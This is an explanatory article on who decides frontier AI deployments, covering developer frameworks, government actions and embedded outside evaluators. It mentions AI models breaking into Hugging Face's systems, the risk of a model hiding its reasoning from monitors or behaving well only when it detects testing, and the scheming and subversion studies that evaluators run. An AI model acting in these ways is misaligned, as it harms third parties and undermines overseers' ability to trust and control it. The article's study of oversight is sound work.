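# Deployment decisions for frontier AI models: who decides, under what constraints, and on what continuing evidence

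## What a deployment decision is and who has a hand in it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A deployment decision determines whether such a model goes into use, who may use it and with which safeguards. The developer, the company that trained the model, usually decides first. Outside evaluators, governments, insurers and customers can also influence the decision, and people in the field disagree about how much influence each should have.

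Deployment is better understood as a series of decisions that starts before training and ends when the developer switches the model off. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines deployment decisions more narrowly, as the act of releasing AI systems as models, applications or services. But it also describes a repeated process in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer adds more safeguards, halts the deployment or recalls a model already on the market. The paper also notes that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside sees them.

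### Seven stages, and what the decider can still undo

| Stage | The choice | What the decider can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Whether to train the model, and when | Nearly everything, since no model exists yet |
| Internal deployment | Whether staff may use the model for real work inside the company that trained it | Access. Code the model has written and damage it has done remain |
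| Limited release | Which outsiders get the model first | Access for a short list of known users, though not what they have already made with it |
| General release | Whether to open the model to all customers | Access, at a higher price: many people now depend on the service, and past misuse stands |
| Open weights | Whether to publish the model's trained parameters for download | Almost nothing. Copies stay on other people's machines, where their owners can strip out safeguards |
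| Later changes | Whether to ship a new version, connect new tools or loosen a filter | The change itself, by rollback to an earlier version, if the developer still hosts the model |
| Withdrawal | Whether to take the model out of use | The withdrawal. Customers bear the interruption |

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took a decision at the earliest of these stages in late 2026. It postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wanted time to tighten security and to improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend. Outsiders can't easily check a decision this early. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date.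 (The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because it had told investors of the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.)

Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have become more open about external releases, but that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use. Some researchers suspect that many companies have no real procedure for these decisions.

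Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and to wider groups as evidence comes in, so that a flaw may surface while the developer can still contact every user. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way, though not by its own preference. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government had asked for a staggered launch with approval customer by customer. OpenAI began with a few trusted partners on 26 June 2026, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

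On 12 June the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the episode a "chaotic" ban on foreign users. The product line later continued, and Tech Trenches records a Fable 5.2 in November. The government could cut off access only because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. A similar order against an open-weight model would have bound the publisher, but copies already downloaded would have kept working.

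### The five parties and their powers

The developer approves deployment, since nobody else can launch the model, and most large developers have published rules for when they will refuse to launch. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frontier safety policies in December 2025, nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Developers sometimes don't say who inside the company makes the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its go/no-go protocol because the company had published a matrix for deployment decisions without saying who makes them. The same company scored zero on whether it names the people responsible for each risk.

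An evaluator or auditor advises, and its influence depends on what the developer lets it see and what it may publish. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began such work at Anthropic in October 2026 and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions because it can't show the public everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. It also says an evaluator should own no shares in the company under review. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive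 had promised.

Governments can block a deployment, but they more often make requests of developers. The US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give agencies up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The order creates no licence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, and a developer may decline. Public release normally comes after the partner phase, so ordinary customers may wait more than 30 days, as Fenwick, a law firm, notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank critical of the administration, argues that the export controls on Anthropic in effect turned this invitation into a licensing requirement. Outsiders had trouble checking that claim against the rules because the administration had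 not published its framework by mid-October, as Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions*. In the European Union, *Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

An insurer that covers a developer or a customer against claims for harm can charge more for a riskier model, require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, exclude some kinds of harm, or refuse to provide cover. It has no influence over a company willing to go without insurance.

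A deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own product or operations, can decline to buy the model. A hospital might reject a model for drafting discharge letters, or allow it for letters but not for dosing. Its refusal protects only its own patients unless enough other buyers do the same. The US government is also a deployer, and Fenwick points out that it is a major customer of many AI companies, which gives its voluntary requests some extra force.

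### From voluntary policies to laws and accords

METR proposed in 2023 that developers publish safety policies, and the first company piloted one that September. The UK government then suggested in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if safeguards were not in place. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. US federal policy temporarily moved the other way when President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI in January 2025. Binding rules came first in Europe, where duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement powers, including recalls, began a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California also passed a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework.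 The federal government returned to the subject with the June 2026 order, and in September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges on controls and audits. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By then, California lawmakers were considering proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

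### The evidence on the table

Most deciders never examine a model themselves. They read documents about it, and a handful of terms recur in those documents.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI sets one at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering out questions about growing a pathogen, limiting access, monitoring use, or protecting the model from theft.

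Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Suppose a filter stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. The residual risk includes the harm people could do with answers to the other five, and the harm from any kind of request that the filter's designers never thought of. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that good choices can make the risks very small but never precisely zero (Amodei, 2026). Because any estimate of residual risk may be too low, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a safety margin, for example to allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out.

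A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind wrote one to show that its models were unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims against their developer's wishes). Its evidence came from tests of stealth and of how well a model understands its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the document in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. If nobody relied on it, outsiders can learn little from it about why Google released the model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has identified and may give false comfort where hazards are hard to model. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*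 (2026), a decision-maker needs to understand the decision and its framing, the system in its setting, and why the argument for safety should count as sufficient.

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Google calls its system cards "model cards", and it reported in the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro that an experimental version had not reached an alert threshold for dangerous capability. A risk report is periodic and covers all of a developer's models and practices, so it can include a model that only employees use. Anthropic issues risk reports, and METR has reviewed several.

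Evidence keeps arriving after release. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence on how a deployed model behaves and how people use it, for example by searching for accounts being used to build malware. A serious incident is an event involving a model that causes or nearly causes grave harm and that must be reported under a law or policy, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's servers.

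### What the decision weighs

The decider then compares the residual risk with the benefit of use and with what would be lost by waiting. Established safety practice is to sort risks into those that are unacceptable, those worth reducing as far as is reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept. In aviation, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas frontier developers mostly set their own limits, as Ziosi and colleagues observe.

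While a developer waits to deploy a model, users go without its benefits and the developer loses revenue and competitive position. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Part of the loss is private, however, because society loses very little when a customer goes to a rival with an equally good model.

An invented example shows why it matters who does the comparing. A developer has finished its usual tests and could run one more round before release. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d the chance that the extra round finds it in time, L the loss avoided if it does, and C the cost of testing, delay included. The extra round is worth its cost if

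p × d × L > C.

If p = 2%, d = 50%, L = $10 billion and C = $50 million, the test is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $100 million to society. That is twice what it costs, so society should wait. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, because the rest would fall on people who could never recover it from the company, the test is worth only $10 million to the developer. That is less than the test costs, so the developer releases the model without waiting.

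The developer in this example accepts every number and is not being careless. It would run the test only if it bore more than half of the loss, or if the chance of a serious flaw were above 10%. For society, the test is worth running whenever that chance is above 1%.

Handing the decision to someone else may only replace one error with another. An official who is blamed for disasters but not for delays will treat C as zero, and may insist on the test even if it costs $500 million, five times what it is worth. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million values the test at $5 million, less than the developer does.

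Nobody knows p, d or L with much confidence, especially for rare, severe harms with little history. L also depends on the stage of deployment. If the developer hosts the model, releases it to a small group and can roll it back quickly, a missed flaw might cost $2 billion instead of $10 billion. The extra test would then save only $20 million on average, and release would be the right choice for society too. Open weights cannot be rolled back, so L stays at $10 billion.

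## The view that the developer should decide under its own published rules

A developer that would bear only part of the harm from a bad release has reason to test too little. People who want the developer to keep the decision answer that it can bind itself by publishing rules before it knows what its next model can do, because it would be harmed by breaking them. In the invented example, the extra round of tests cost $50 million and was worth $10 million to the developer. A developer that had publicly promised to run those tests would do so if breaking the promise cost it more than $40 million in lost customers, departing staff and trouble with regulators.

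A developer faces a penalty for breaking its own rule only if outsiders can tell that it has done so, and the penalty shrinks if the developer can quietly rewrite the rule first. Much therefore depends on who inside the company signs off on what, and on who can change the rules.

### The case for the developer

The developer knows the model best. It has versions without safeguards, training records and logs of how its staff use the models, and it can't safely make all of this public. Its staff also know how tests go wrong. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may reveal more capabilities later.

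Holders of this view doubt that anyone could write the right tests into law. A year after Anthropic published the first version of its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and asked instead for an argument that a model is far enough from a dangerous capability. It made the change because fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

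A company can also change its rules about as fast as the technology changes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), one version clarified a definition that readers had found ambiguous, about five weeks after the company published it. EU law moved more slowly, with enforcement starting a year after the duties took effect.

In an emergency, a developer can also act faster than any outside regulator could. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Control Room, a system that authorises research jobs, can cut a job off from its model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. A regulator could, however, require every developer to have such a switch.

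Amodei calls the remaining part of the argument a "race to the top". When a developer adopts a safeguard, it becomes more attractive to careful customers and to researchers who worry about safety, so its rivals copy the safeguard to avoid losing them. Some evidence suggests that practices spread this way. OpenAI acknowledges drawing on METR's proposal for scaling policies and on what it calls industry best practice. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, though it doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. Lawmakers then built on these practices, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California and EU requirements.

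It is hard to say how much of this spread came from competition. Governments organised the Seoul summit, and some of the companies that made promises there might never have done so just to attract customers or staff.

Competition can also weaken a developer's rules. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since April 2025 reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. Anthropic gave a related reason for its February 2026 rewrite of its rules, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic may be right, but its argument is in tension with the idea of a race to the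 top, in which the careful developer is supposed to set the pace.

### OpenAI: an advisory group recommends and leadership decides

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could create new ones.

Before a release, OpenAI staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company, reads both reports and assesses the residual risk. It then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and an appendix on governance allows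 the board to reverse them. (The board had a veto under the original rules too, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023).)

The advisory group therefore can't stop a launch on its own, and its members work for the people they advise. The board can stop a launch, but it would have to overturn a decision management had already made, probably using evidence management had supplied.

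OpenAI's 2023 rules set a more definite limit than its 2025 rules. The company scored each model after accounting for its safeguards. It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Under the 2025 rules, leadership must judge whether the safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. This is more flexible, but an outsider would find it harder to show that OpenAI had made the wrong decision.

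OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the new laws. It kept the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document covers risks of severe harm, including events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk. The company must also document why it accepts the remaining risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

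However, OpenAI does not put a number on "acceptable". The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion describe how severe an event would have to be, but OpenAI does not specify how likely such an event may be before it refuses to launch. Two people could read the same framework and test results correctly and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Under the framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, also oversees these risks for EU purposes. That board and the Safety and Security Committee receive any material change to the framework, and OpenAI publishes the change with its reasons within 30 days. The company promises to reassess the framework at least once a year. It may ask outside experts for an opinion on a proposed deployment, but it doesn't have to.

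OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. The board committee oversees these decisions, which "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The word "may" means a model could advance without the group's advice.

By OpenAI's own account, its Preparedness Framework is overdue for replacement. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023. No new version seems to have appeared by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes that model's system card, which still applies the old levels. OpenAI rated the model Critical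 for cybersecurity and High for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement.

### What OpenAI's rules require at the Critical level

The Frontier Governance Framework places a model in Tier 3, OpenAI's top level for cyber capability, if the model, equipped with tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches Tier 3 if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

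OpenAI uses more than test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It starts with tests it can run cheaply and often, which measure stand-ins for the real ability. A strong result on these doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold, though a weak one can help rule it out. OpenAI also consults experts, has people attack the model and commissions more expensive outside evaluations before making what it calls a holistic judgement. It has treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out.

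On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applied its strictest security to work involving Astra and kept a significant number of jobs paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI had already required monitoring of training and tests that involved tools, and it extended that requirement to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm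 was false. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI worked out many of these requirements in the weeks around the threshold decision, partly in response to a separate incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework had set the aim of sufficiently minimising the risk but left the means open. A defender of company rules could fairly say that nobody in April 2025 knew how to isolate a model that didn't exist yet. A critic could reply that a rule doesn't constrain a developer much if the developer decides what it requires after crossing the threshold. The critic's argument is stronger on outside checking, because outsiders had little to compare the new safeguards with.

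Once OpenAI judges the safeguards adequate, the advisory group makes a recommendation and leadership decides, as usual. The Critical level therefore imposes conditions rather than a ban. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers with that rating, less than two months after scrapping an earlier update to the model, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. The company now also wants written safety arguments before it continues a major training run, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes these as a goal it is still working towards.

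### Anthropic: two officers decide and the board hears afterwards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the structure introduced in February, separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help a person with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of biological or chemical weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with its model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but doesn't guarantee it.

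Anthropic's promise is weaker for more dangerous AI. Another threshold is AI that doubles the speed of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain. For models this capable, Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it can't guarantee safety on its own.

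Anthropic makes some promises that depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay its own model until its measures match theirs. The company admits it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

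A separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for improving security and other safeguards. Anthropic publicly grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. It says it will try not to lower goals merely because it failed to reach them.

The main document for decisions is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic sets out the procedure in this order:

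1. Its experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak arguments, and trusted outsiders usually comment as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the deployment or development that depends on it.
4. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint some of its directors.

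In February the policy provided for "separate internal reviewers" at the second step. By July it required only that Anthropic seek comprehensive internal feedback, so the people giving it no longer have to be separate from those who wrote the draft.

The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision after the two officers have made it. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to a risk that other companies are creating anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. Requiring their approval here is sensible, since almost any developer could use the same argument to justify almost any release. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so could influence whether this requirement applies.

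Risk reports do not come out with each new model. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A model that is a smaller advance may not be covered until the next report, and by then customers could have been using it for months.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a great deal of power for one employee. The officer approves deployments, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it. The February version of Anthropic's policy includes several checks. Staff can report a breach anonymously and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the officer. A board member must be among the recipients if the complaint concerns the officer. About once a year an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether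 its decisions were good. Since April the Trust has also been able to ask for an external review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers that Anthropic picks.

Anthropic's procedure for changing its rules matters as much as the other rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that standard.

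Neither change was necessarily wrong, and outsiders know about both because Anthropic publishes its revisions. But both times, the company relaxed a requirement that was hard to satisfy. The risk to a developer's reputation from breaking a rule is a weak constraint if the developer can amend the rule a week before it applies.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels and prepares a response when a model reaches a threshold. Under the third version, from September 2025, once a model has reached a critical capability level, Google makes it generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. An earlier version listed three internal councils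 that might approve a response, joined by "and/or", without specifying which of them made the final decision.

Meta's first framework, of February 2025, ties the decision more closely to the risk level. Meta keeps a "high" risk model inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk, and stops developing a "critical" one. xAI's framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and should be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Outsiders can check these limits more easily than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized", but the MASK limit may be too lenient, since a model that is dishonest 49% of the time would meet it.

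| Developer and rules | Who recommends | Who approves | Who can overrule | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | The board | The board's Safety and Security Committee; OpenAI Ireland's directors for EU purposes |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Experts who draft the risk report, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, by withholding approval where the case rests largely on rivals' risks | The board and the Trust, then the public in a redacted report |
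| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, third version (September 2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Unclear | Government authorities, in some serious cases |

### How outsiders have graded the rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. The governance criteria include named owners for each risk, a committee that oversees risk and a clear protocol for deciding whether to proceed. The companies scored between 8% and 35%.

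The study also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. A race to the top in which every developer matched its best rivals would therefore stop at about half marks, because on many criteria no company has yet done well. Almost all the companies failed to set numerical limits on the risk they would accept or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

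These scores measure only what companies have written. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or make careful decisions that it never describes. The scores also predate Anthropic's February rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's newer document names more of the people and boards involved, but it still gives no number for acceptable risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies. In the summer 2026 edition, the institute urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group and found that Google DeepMind had not made clear who has the authority to decide.

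The advice to OpenAI would give the advisory group a veto. That would make a rushed launch harder, since executives under commercial pressure could no longer overrule their safety staff. But it might move the pressure onto the group, especially if those executives choose its members. A veto would probably need protected appointments and a public record of when the group used it. Google DeepMind's problem is simpler to fix, because the company would only have to name the body that decides.

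Anthropic itself does not present company rules as the final arrangement. It concedes in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It concludes that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

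## The view that independent evaluators must check the decision

People who want independent checks agree with Anthropic that third parties should judge a developer's safety arguments. They mainly object that the developer writes the documents that show whether it has kept its own rules, and chooses what to leave out. An outsider who reads a risk report can tell whether its argument makes sense, but not whether the omitted evidence would have weakened it.

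Anthropic points out that publishing all of that evidence could help attackers and competitors. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that an independent party can examine the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. The public then has some reason to believe or doubt the developer's claim without seeing the material itself.

METR's work at Anthropic provides the best evidence for this view. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. METR saw a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.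 According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also concluded that the public report understated how much AI development was accelerating. Someone who read only the public report would have had trouble discovering this.

Apollo also argues that detecting a scheming model takes different skills from building a good product, and that an evaluator can develop those skills once and use them at several companies. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. It also admits that this approach works only if outside assessment becomes normal practice, since one cooperative developer can't support a whole profession of evaluators.

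### From testing a finished model to working inside the company

In the most limited form of access, the developer lets outside evaluators run their own tests on a finished model before release, sometimes for less than a week and sometimes for more than 20 working days. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 this way in September 2026. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, METR looked only at whether the model could accelerate AI research and did not assess its alignment. METR's summary is therefore not a general safety approval. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

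Such tests are also less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested, because a deceptive model could then behave well for evaluators and differently for customers, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Testing only the finished model is also too late to prevent harm from the developer's internal use.

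An evaluator with somewhat more access can review the developer's risk report, as METR did for another section of Anthropic's August report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Even an unused veto makes a favourable review less convincing, because the public might never have seen an unfavourable one.

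A review can find serious faults in a developer's reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and judged that the results provided little information about the overall risk.

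Some major releases have had no independent review of a particular risk. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of its non-public evidence on chemical and biological risk for that model. Anthropic's own finding depended largely on subjective evidence, so the reviewers asked for an outside check at every major release.

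In an audit against a standard, the evaluator checks whether the company has met a given rule. Financial auditors work this way, but they have detailed accounting rules to apply. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's closest equivalent to such an audit is the yearly outside review of its procedures. An auditor would struggle to apply OpenAI's undefined standard of "acceptable" risk.

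Embedded evaluators have the most access. They can watch a model develop during training, follow deployment decisions and talk to the staff involved. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. An evaluator's test questions may end up in a later model's training data if a developer sees them, and a good score would then mean little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that a workable system has to protect both sides' secrets.

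### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October 2026. The company is developing three tiers of access, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
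- The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, with publication rights much like those of the second.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers and office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's network architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

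These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies have some reason to worry. According to METR's *Updates*, METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

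SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and their safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

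### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which gives four organisations separate tasks.

Apollo will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer, which it calls subversion. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
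2. Demanding tests, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use might mean only that nobody had noticed an attempt.

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

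The limits on using what employees say are stricter. Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a model. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no document that proves it, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account. It can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

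METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. The two have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

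*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the nonprofit research lab Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models, which are the ones the public knows least about. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete findings, so it will have some evidence that did not come from management.

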